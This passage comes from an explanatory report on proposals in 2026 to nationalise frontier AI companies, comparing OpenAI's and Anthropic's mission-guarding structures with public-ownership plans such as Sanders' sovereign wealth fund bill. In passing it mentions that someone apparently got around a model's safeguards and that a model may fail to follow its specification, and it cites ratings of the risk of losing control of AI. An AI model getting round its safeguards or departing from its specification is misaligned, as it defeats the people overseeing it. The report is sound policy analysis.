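# Nationalising AI companies: would it change their safety incentives and their adherence to their missions?

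## What nationalising an AI company could mean

Nationalisation transfers a company's ownership and control to the state. Governments have nationalised railways, coal mines, banks and oil fields, usually arguing that the industry mattered too much to leave to private owners. In 2026 American politicians and commentators began to argue the same about frontier AI companies, the few developers of the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Supporters expect a publicly owned developer to take more care than one that must earn a return for shareholders, and its models to serve the public's values. Opponents doubt one or both of these claims, or fear state control more than shareholder control.

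Much of what people want from nationalisation is a say over who holds the models, who may use them and when a company may release them. As The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out, a government can gain much of this without seizing anything.

### Who owns the companies now

Private investors own most of the frontier AI industry, though they do not always run it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given the right to choose directors to a separate body set up to protect the company's mission. The ownership figures for OpenAI below come from its *Our structure* page and date from October 2025, so later fundraising will have changed them. The figures for Anthropic come from its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

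| Company | Main owners | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, the OpenAI Foundation 26%, employees and other investors 47% | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director and can replace them at any time |
| Anthropic | Public and private shareholders, among them Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the co-founders' special share decides the other three |
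| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Alphabet's board; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the shareholder votes |
| Meta | Public shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026 | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX |

OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on a stock market, and the company has delayed its listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The entry for Anthropic is simplified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

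Several events made nationalisation a live question in 2026. In February the Department of War (the Pentagon) quarrelled in public with Anthropic, which would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards national defence, and then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of such a lab. Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and The Cairo Review argues that a company that does this has already accepted the central premise of state control. In June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Senator Bernie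 Sanders wanted to go further, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Within days the R Street Institute published *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By July OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). At the end of October the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Three weeks later Anthropic completed a stock market flotation that left it with about $117 billion in new money.

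### The forms of state involvement

Proposals called nationalisation differ in who appoints the directors, who receives the profit, who can stop a model's release, and who answers to voters for the result.

In the strongest form of nationalisation, the state takes over the whole company and turns it into a government agency or a national laboratory. If it becomes an agency, a president or minister appoints its head, its staff become public employees, and its earnings go to the treasury. At American national laboratories, such as the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, the government owns the site and sets the task, while a contractor runs daily operations. Under either arrangement, officials can stop a release by refusing to approve it. The elected head of government answers for their decisions, though secrecy can limit this accountability by hiding what happened from the legislature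 and voters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an extreme version called the "US National Project", in which the American government itself races to build advanced AI and to establish control over its development worldwide.

If the state takes a majority stake, the company continues to exist, with its own board and employees and usually some private shareholders. The state elects the directors, who can withhold a model or dismiss a chief executive who insists on releasing it. The state and the other shareholders share the profit in proportion to their holdings. Norway owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor on roughly these terms. Voters have less direct control than they would over a government agency, because a minister votes the state's shares but the directors owe their duties to the company and may refuse an instruction that would harm it.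 If the state owns exactly half the shares, it can block a shareholder resolution but cannot pass one alone, so its control depends on how many board seats come with the shares.

A public stake of less than half mostly gives the government a claim on future profit. The United States already holds a minority stake in the chipmaker Intel, and India's government may take a small one in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer that has used publicly funded computing power. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes the lightest versions, which are non-voting shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price). A public fund would hold them and could spend the returns on computing power for universities or on retraining workers. The other shareholders would still appoint the directors, and the government could not stop the company from releasing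 a model. Voters could hold a minister accountable for the fund's returns, but hardly for the company's decision to release a dangerous model. Kalash wants the government's control to be this limited, and would cap or suspend the votes on any ordinary shares it held so that politicians could not use the stake to influence what models say.

A golden share is a special share or right that lets a government veto certain company decisions, with little or no claim on the profit. Private shareholders still choose most or all of the directors. The US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025 and can use it to block plant closures and a move of the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company would let the government block a release only if its terms covered releases. With such a term, it would give the government more power over safety than even 30 per cent of the ordinary shares,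 so the size of a government's holding is a poor guide to its power. A minister would have to defend using the veto, but could answer criticism for not using it by saying that the company had made the decision.

In the last form, the state owns no shares but controls the company by law or contract, through licences, export rules, purchasing and similar means. Private owners keep the board and the profit. When these controls accumulate, people call it soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review predicts that the American government will move towards it in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then requiring permission for particular training runs and releases, and finally placing classified work inside the companies with priority access to their computing capacity. An executive order of June 2026 fits near the start of this sequence. It sets up a voluntary process for officials to examine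 a model for 30 days before release, and rejects licensing. Whether officials are accountable to voters depends on the legal basis for their control. A regulator acting under a statute must justify a refusal to the courts and the legislature, while an official who makes an informal request to the company does not have to.

### Ownership, control and accountability

Ownership is a claim on a company's profit and on the proceeds of any sale. Control is the power to make its decisions. Accountability means that whoever makes those decisions must explain them and can lose office over them. The owner of a corner shop takes the profit, makes the decisions and answers for them, though not to voters. In an AI company, these roles can easily be split among different people or institutions.

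Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic but have no vote on general matters. The co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profit (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A government could therefore buy a larger stake than Amazon's and still have no vote on general matters.

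A government can also control a company without owning it. In June 2026 the American government had Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. The government owned no controlling stake in Anthropic. Officials gave no evidence or specifics, and The Cairo Review could not establish who had the authority to decide. Its best reconstruction is that cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision between them. So although the government had exercised control, a voter who disliked the outcome would have struggled to find out who was responsible.

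OpenAI's reorganisation of October 2025 shows that a company can be held accountable to the public without being publicly owned. Before completing it, OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are elected officials. Neither state owned or ran the company, yet its managers had to explain themselves to people whom voters can remove. A good reason for public control is therefore not enough to justify public ownership, which itself brings accountability only if it is designed to.

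### Why owners might matter for safety

A safety incentive is what decision-makers gain or lose by spending more time or money on preventing harm. The standard worry about private developers is that this incentive is too weak because much of the harm would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people outside the decision and the decision-makers would not count it. Suppose that another month of testing would cost a company $100 million in lost sales and prevent an expected $500 million of damage, of which the company would have borne only $50 million through lawsuits and lost customers. Society would gain a net $400 million from the extra month, but the company would lose $50 million, so a company that considers only its own finances would release the model now.

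A public owner could take the full $500 million into account, but it might not, because ministers may care more about an election or a military rival than about damage to strangers.

Some private companies have tried to correct their incentives themselves. Anthropic (2026) states its mission as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone. Mission adherence means acting on such a purpose even when doing so means giving up money, speed or power; acting on it when it is also profitable is weak evidence of adherence. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form in which a for-profit company's directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company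 affects. Directors of an ordinary corporation can also spend money on safety, but they generally have to argue that shareholders will eventually gain. Directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to make that argument, though the legal form doesn't specify how much they should spend.

### Where a model's values come from

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but doesn't settle how it behaves. Developers therefore write a specification of how the model should act, such as which requests it should refuse, how it should treat contested political questions and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.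 In a further round of training, people or other models grade the model's answers, partly against this document, and developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the specification guides training and isn't programmed directly into the model, the trained model can fail to follow it.

A new contract or owner does not change a model's behaviour overnight, because that behaviour is stored in the weights. In a fictional story by jhallard, the Department of War obtains Anthropic's newest model without the company's usual terms of service. The model still declines work that it classifies as automated killing or domestic surveillance, because its refusals, like those of real models, come from training and not from a separate filter that someone could switch off. The department has to demand a retrained model, and it needs the company's researchers to produce one.

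A model can be called "aligned with public values" if its written specification matches what the public would endorse through some fair procedure, and the trained model follows that specification. Nationalisation would directly affect the first condition, because the state would gain the right to write the specification. It could help with the second only indirectly, for instance by paying for longer testing, because the government would inherit the company's imperfect training methods.

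The case for public ownership rests on two claims that need separate evidence. One is that it would make AI safer, with fewer accidents, less misuse and a smaller chance that developers lose control of a system. The other is that it would make AI truer to public values. A state laboratory might improve safety by testing every model for a year and guarding the weights closely, yet make the model less faithful to public values by training it to flatter the governing party. It might also give voters exactly the model they asked for but leave them less safe, if they asked for early release and few refusals.

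Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, compare a US National Project with a "Light-Touch" world in which private companies carry on much as now. They rate the risk of misuse as high in the Light-Touch world and low under the national project. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. The risk that some harmful set of values or regime becomes permanent is medium in the Light-Touch world and high under the national project. These ratings are their own judgements, and their project includes a race for world dominance, so the differences in risk cannot be attributed to public ownership alone.

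## The case for private companies bound to a mission

One way to address a shareholder-owned company's weak safety incentive is to let investors keep their profit but not their control. The company adopts a mission clause, a provision in a charter, trust or legal agreement that allows or requires it to put its mission before profit. It also has a mission guardian, a body with no financial stake that can overrule investors for the sake of the mission. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a version of this arrangement.

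### Capital without control

The first argument for private companies bound to a mission is that they can raise enough money to study the risks of the most capable models. This research requires such models, and no charity has paid for the computing capacity needed to build them. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm four years later because donations could not cover its costs. A careful developer that turned investors away would soon be working on outdated models, and its caution would protect few people because its rivals would keep building the dangerous ones.

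Investors who supply money on this scale normally expect votes in return. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's outside lawyers described their way around this. They added a trust to an ordinary public benefit corporation and gave it special shares that would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, a majority. Investors would keep their claim on the profit, but trustees with no share in it would eventually choose most of the board.

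Anthropic makes the rest of the case in its share prospectus. It lists among its advantages a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing", and calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). It also warns buyers that its governance may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. The company says it already makes such decisions, and gives the example that it does not develop image and video generators, although they would sell, because it wants the computing capacity for research and safety. This example is weaker than it sounds, since the same capacity could go to products that sell better. Limiting access to an early version of Mythos is a stronger example, because it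 meant turning away customers for a product that already existed.

Private ownership also lets a company refuse its government. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and suffered for it, but the decision was the company's to make. The director of a state laboratory who refused a minister in the same way could expect to be dismissed.

The argument from capital also implies a limit on how cautious a company can be. If a developer does good only by staying at the frontier, it can't pause for long while others continue. Mowshowitz finds this constraint in Anthropic's own filing. The company's core plan is to use its models to build better ones faster, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. It will accept outside evaluators on its premises, but in his reading it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

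### What benefit corporation law asks of directors

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Such a company must name a specific public benefit in its charter, and Anthropic's is its mission. The directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, according to the opening pages of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

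The statute does not specify how to weigh these interests. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed decision, free of conflicts of interest, that a person of sound judgement could approve. Owning shares in the company is not in itself a conflict. Courts will therefore review how directors reached their decision, but hardly ever whether they struck the right balance.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they need a minimum holding. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, they need either 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's flotation therefore greatly reduced the holding required. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the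 IPO*, so 2 per cent was worth about $19 billion. After the flotation, $2 million of stock was enough, or about 22,500 shares at the 20 November closing price of $88.91. A few wealthy people worried about safety could now sue together, and so could a hedge fund that thought the company too cautious.

People outside the company cannot enforce this law. Suppose that criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital is among those whose interests the directors had to balance, but the statute does not give directors a duty to anyone based on that person's interest in the public benefit. The hospital might sue for negligence, as it could sue any company, but it couldn't sue over how the directors balanced those interests.

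So the law permits restraint much more than it compels it. If directors consider the matter properly, the law protects them from stockholders whether they delay a model for more tests or release it at once. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to its stockholders. It can also give up its public benefit status through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs the approval of the board and a majority of the stockholders' votes.

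Anthropic accepts this diagnosis. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the legal form allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public, and gives this as a reason for adding the trust. A company that wants to bind its directors, rather than just permit them to consider the public, has to do so in its own documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this in different ways.

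### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI first proposed to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. It adopted its present structure only after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to change that plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings could intervene because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. Her review lasted more than a year.

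The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the full terms. The OpenAI Foundation has power over the company's board through a special class of shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

On safety and security, the agreement goes well beyond benefit corporation law. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest, so the usual three-way balance doesn't apply. A director who argued for an early release because a delay would cost too much would be breaking the company's charter. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain called the rule a "critical foundational requirement". They also note that it covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does, which leaves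 less room to relabel a safety question as a commercial one.

That committee is the strongest safety body in either company. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require changes or halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. It belongs to the Foundation, not the company. Its chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. However, the chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

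The attorneys general mainly gained rights to information rather than powers to make decisions. Senior managers must be available every quarter to meet the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The office must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the mission, a weakening of its right to appoint directors or a move of the headquarters out of the state. It can hire experts to study such a change at the Foundation's expense, and can take disputes to a San Francisco court. The notice requirement does not cover the release of a model, however dangerous. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, whereas the statute requires only a report to stockholders every two years.

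The weakest part of this structure is the Foundation's independence. It owned 26 per cent of the company in October 2025, so it is not a guardian without a financial stake. If a delay took $1 billion off the company's value, the Foundation would have $260 million less to give away. Its directors do not receive that money themselves, but they may sincerely believe that a richer foundation serves humanity better. Most of them could also sit on the company's board, since OpenAI promised only that, within a year, at least two of them, including the committee's chair, would not be on it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Foundation's board can also give up its special shares, though it would have to notify California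 first.

### Anthropic since its flotation

Anthropic divides ownership and control among five classes of shares. The share terms come from its November 2026 prospectus, and the number of board seats comes from Zinner.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
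| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders, with a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides all other shareholder matters. The founders need the special share because they own little of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, holds about 2 per cent, and the other six founders have similar stakes, according to The Next Web. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute the 50.1 per cent, so Anthropic can keep selling shares to the public without weakening the founders' control.

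The founders vote their special share as a group. Any four of the seven can direct its votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If a majority cannot agree, the votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A founder who leaves the company, dies or sells too many shares can lose membership of the group, and the special share starts to expire when two or fewer founders or successors remain.

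These founders do have a financial stake. At the May 2026 valuation, 2 per cent of Anthropic was worth about $19 billion. The seven have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would still leave Amodei with nearly $4 billion. Their control protects the company from impatient investors but does not protect the public from the founders' misjudgement or ambition.

The trustees are supposed to provide that protection. Anthropic describes them as "financially disinterested" people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust has five places, one of which was vacant at the time of the flotation. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. No voter or investor has any part in the choice. A trust like this could make Anthropic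 safer without making its models reflect public values any better, because only the trustees, the directors they pick and the founders define "the long-term benefit of humanity".

The trust also has a less strict mandate than OpenAI's committee. Anthropic created it to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals", which include stockholders' returns. Its stated purpose includes no rule like OpenAI's that money must not count in safety decisions. Popular AI notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence the company through the directors they elect and the advice they give. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The directors it has elected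 include Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

### Who can overrule the trust

A mission's guardian is weak if investors can dismiss it, and early accounts of Anthropic's trust gave investors roughly that power. Anthropic's lawyers wrote in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers, and called this "a kind of failsafe". The company confirmed that this would not require the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* presents both statements, and its title reflects the worry that, if the required supermajority were low enough, a few large investors could remove the trust as soon as it became inconvenient. In June 2026, when Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for the flotation, Fortune (2026) still described an investor supermajority as able to terminate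 the trust.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), examined the company's charter as it stood shortly before the flotation and found no provision that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version, had reached a similar conclusion. Because the charter seemed to contain no override, loops reasoned that it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have bound the trust to appoint certain directors.

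If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the flotation appears to have moved the override to the founders and employees acting together. The employees would naturally use their Class E shares for this, since those shares give them no profit and a vote only on limited matters. If that is right, the investor supermajority no longer exists in its old form, though it is unclear whether Anthropic repealed or rewrote the clause.

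Even if the clause were unchanged, investors probably couldn't use it without the founders. Outside shareholders hold at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they can't reach a simple majority on their own, let alone a supermajority. They could use the override alone only if the clause counted shares owned rather than votes, or counted each class of shares separately.

This is probably an improvement for safety. An investor bloc led by Amazon or a pension fund would have had mostly financial reasons to remove the trustees. Anthropic's staff know the models better, and many of them joined because of the mission. But employees of technology companies usually hold substantial stock, and the founders certainly do, so the people who can now overrule the trustees have a financial stake that the trustees lack. Mowshowitz expects power to pass to the trust as founders leave.

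### A three-month delay, traced through both companies

Suppose the board of each company wants to hold back a finished, profitable model for three more months of safety tests, at the cost of a tenth of one quarter's revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. The delay would cost it about $1.7 billion in sales, against an operating profit of about $1.8 billion. Much of the loss would come out of that profit, because the company orders its computing capacity well in advance and has to pay for it regardless.

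At OpenAI, the company's board could order the delay, and the Safety and Security Committee could order it even if the board objected. Microsoft could not block either decision despite its large stake, because it appoints no directors. Only the Foundation's board could reverse the delay, by dismissing the company's directors and appointing others who would release the model. If the committee had ordered the delay, the Foundation could take away the committee's power to do so, but only after notifying California's attorney general. An attorney general who thought the Foundation was acting for money could argue in court that its directors had broken their duty to the mission and the public.

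Stockholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit against OpenAI's directors. While the company is unlisted, they would need 2 per cent of the shares to sue, which Microsoft has and most employees do not. They would also have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or plainly irrational. On a safety question, the directors could reply that the charter forbade them to consider the lost revenue. Investors could do more damage by refusing to buy new shares, or by offering less for them when the company lists in 2027. One critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI responded to a difficult flotation by asking the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

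At Anthropic, a board vote would settle the matter. If all four of the trust's directors favoured the delay, they would win four to three even if Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, both opposed it. In October 2026, however, one of the trust's seats was empty, and loops notes that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. If the board had split three to three, Dario Amodei alone would have decided whether to release the model. One of the trust's four seats also has an additional approval requirement, so the trust may not be able to fill every seat as it likes.

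Public shareholders could not block or reverse Anthropic's decision. The board decides on releases, and the founders would win any shareholder vote if they agreed. The founders could replace the three directors elected by the general vote, but the trust's directors would still hold a majority on the board. A delay that the trust's directors supported could be reversed only by the trustees, who can remove those directors, or by the founders and employees together, if they can overrule the trust.

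Anthropic would be easier to punish for such a decision than OpenAI. Anyone with $2 million of stock could sue, although the directors would have the same defence of informed judgement, and the company had warned buyers in writing that such decisions might cost them money. Most shareholders would sell instead. A falling share price would hurt employees who hold shares and make the company's next funding round more expensive. Suppliers could also put pressure on Anthropic, because their contracts govern when it can draw financing and what happens if it misses its rent. Zinner finds no sign that a supplier has used these rights to influence the company, but suppliers could use them if a delay left it short of cash.

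The two structures differ most when the board wants to release the model and someone else wants the three months of tests first. OpenAI's committee can halt the release itself, while Anthropic's trustees can only advise the directors or replace the four they elected. Replacing directors would be a drastic step to take over one model, and a slow one if the release is days away.

Formal powers also matter only if the people who hold them can use them in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but reinstated him within days. A decision by a mission's guardians can fail because staff threaten to leave or a partner offers to hire them, even if no one breaks the rules.

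If neither company's leaders wanted the extra tests, the public could do very little about it. Californians could complain to their elected attorney general, who is entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI's managers but has no power under the agreement to stop a release. No attorney general has an equivalent role at Anthropic, because no charity controls it. A citizen who thought Anthropic's next model was unsafe could write to its trustees, but would need to own 22,500 shares to sue.

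## The case for public ownership

Supporters of public ownership think that citizens who fear an AI company's next model should be heard even if they own no shares. If the public owned the company, its managers would answer to officials, who would answer to voters. Proposals made in 2026 range from taking over failed companies to accepting a small gift of shares.

### Dangerous technology and unaccountable owners

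Ackerman bases his case on the danger of AI, which he calls a weapon of mass destruction, and cites developers' own statements as evidence. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On this view, if people inside the companies believe the risk is that high, a handful of owners should not decide whether the work continues.

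Ackerman also objects to the amount of harm that Anthropic would tolerate. The company has promoted a draft federal bill under which regulators could block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair because the ordinary law on negligence and homicide would still apply below the threshold. Still, he has a point that a company is helping to set the level of risk everyone else must bear.

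He adds that outsiders can't check what the companies tell them. A company about to sell shares gains from sounding powerful, so the public can't tell whether its staff's warnings are sincere or meant to promote the stock. This supports inspection at least as well as nationalisation, since a law could require private laboratories to admit inspectors, while a state laboratory doing military work might reveal less than a listed company has to. The danger of the technology is a better argument for ownership, because an owner can stop work that no legislature thought to forbid, while a regulator needs a legal power for each thing it wants to stop.

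### Two national laboratories and a utility

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a takeover only if the companies fail financially. Bruce Schneier is a computer security expert, and Nathan E. Sanders is a data scientist (not Senator Bernie Sanders). They point out that a frontier model is expensive to train but loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Chinese and open-source developers, only a few months behind, give similar models away. Schneier and Sanders argue that if investors conclude the business will never be profitable, OpenAI and Anthropic will collapse even though many people find their products useful, and that the government should then turn them into public agencies.

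One proposal would split each company in two. Research and product development would work like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, which already manages a research portfolio of about $200 billion. The computing centres would work like a water or electricity utility. Local or regional bodies would own the centres and serve users across the country. Regulators would limit what the centres charge while leaving them enough money for new equipment.

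The two authors expect public ownership to change the companies' behaviour in several ways. An agency funded by public money and regulated fees would not need advertisers, so it would have no reason to train a model to favour their brands. It could accept the cost of using only properly licensed training data. With no trade secrets to guard from competitors, it could publish its models and methods. A common owner could also consider whether another large training run was worth its cost to the public, instead of letting two companies duplicate each other's work. Finally, it could stop pursuing artificial general intelligence and concentrate on making AI useful.

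Most of these changes concern the public's values more than its safety, and Congress could ban advertising or require data licences without owning anything. Openness could even make the public less safe, because publishing a model like Mythos would give criminals its ability to find software vulnerabilities. The stronger safety claims are that a public owner would train fewer large models and stop aiming for general intelligence. But Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would still be privately owned. Even if the government fully merged OpenAI and Anthropic, the number of frontier developers would fall only from five to four, and Congress might want its own laboratory to beat the others.

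So far, investors have not rejected Anthropic. It sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Zinner puts the total sale at nearly $120 billion. Of this, $26 billion came from seven technology companies, five of which already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity and so had their own reasons to support it. The rest came through the public offering, which is strong evidence that the market sees value in the company. OpenAI has not yet faced this test. The proposal therefore remains a plan for a crash, and its authors admit that they don't know when one might come.

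### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, wants the public to take its stake without waiting for a crash. He argues that the companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, and that the public should therefore share the wealth. He compares AI to the oil that pays for public funds in Norway and Alaska. He also wants the government to have enough votes and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens.

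The comparison with oil is weak. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, replies that Norway and Alaska already owned or controlled their resources. No government owns the world's novels and web forums. If the companies took this work wrongly, the people who wrote it have the best claim to payment, and many of them are not American. The senator's argument about power does not depend on who wrote the training data, and it matters more for safety.

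His U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (June 2026), covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. The last category means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The bill would therefore reach chipmakers and cloud providers as well as frontier AI companies.

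Each company would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in newly issued shares. The bill requires the Treasury to hold half of all shares after the payment, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones. Issuing only 50 would give the public a third of the company. An existing shareholder's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent. The company would lose no cash, because its existing shareholders would bear the whole cost.

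The tax also applies to later share issues, including stock paid to staff. Suppose the same company now has 200 shares and sells 25 more to new investors. It must give the public fund another 25, for a total of 250. The fund still owns half and the new investors own 10 per cent, but the earlier private shareholders have fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. In an ordinary share issue, the fund would have shared that dilution. The tax would make raising money more expensive for private shareholders just as the companies need enormous amounts of it.

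Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Alphabet would have to separate from Google DeepMind, and SpaceX from xAI, so that the public received half of each AI company rather than half of its parent. Separation could weaken safety incentives, because Alphabet's advertising profits help pay for DeepMind's research, and an independent DeepMind would have to earn more from its models or find new investors.

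The separation rules would also affect those who guard the companies' missions. An AI company could not share a director with any organisation outside the industry, so Vas Narasimhan could not both run Novartis and sit on Anthropic's board. OpenAI's directors could apparently no longer sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would give the Foundation some of the independence it lacks. But the bill also forbids an organisation with any other business from holding an AI company, and it does not define "held". On a strict reading, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, and the Foundation might have to sell its stake in OpenAI.

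### The commission and its votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These rules may not be enough to keep the members independent. One seat would go to someone with experience of AI, and others to people from labour, privacy, fund management and national security or public safety.

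The commission would cast the fund's votes and put as many directors on each board as the fund's shares allowed. Senator Sanders had promised equal representation, but the bill does not set a number. The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at other shareholders' expense, and no one could sue them for doing so. At most companies, these rules would strengthen safety, because under ordinary company law directors are expected to justify caution by its eventual benefit to shareholders.

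At OpenAI, the bill could have the opposite effect. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. The bill gives the fund's directors five unranked goals and overrides the charter where the two conflict. Those directors could therefore weigh a safety delay against jobs or the company's solvency, which the other directors are not allowed to do.

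The bill makes it difficult for a fund that owned half of every developer to slow them all down at once, because the commission may not use its votes in competing companies to coordinate their competitive conduct. If the commission tried to delay every company's next model by three months, any company could object that release dates are competitive conduct. The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, doubts in *An End to AI Competition?* that anyone could enforce this ban when the fund's directors have the same goals at every company. But a cautious commission would probably obey it, and so give up its most useful power over safety.

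### What the bill would do to Anthropic

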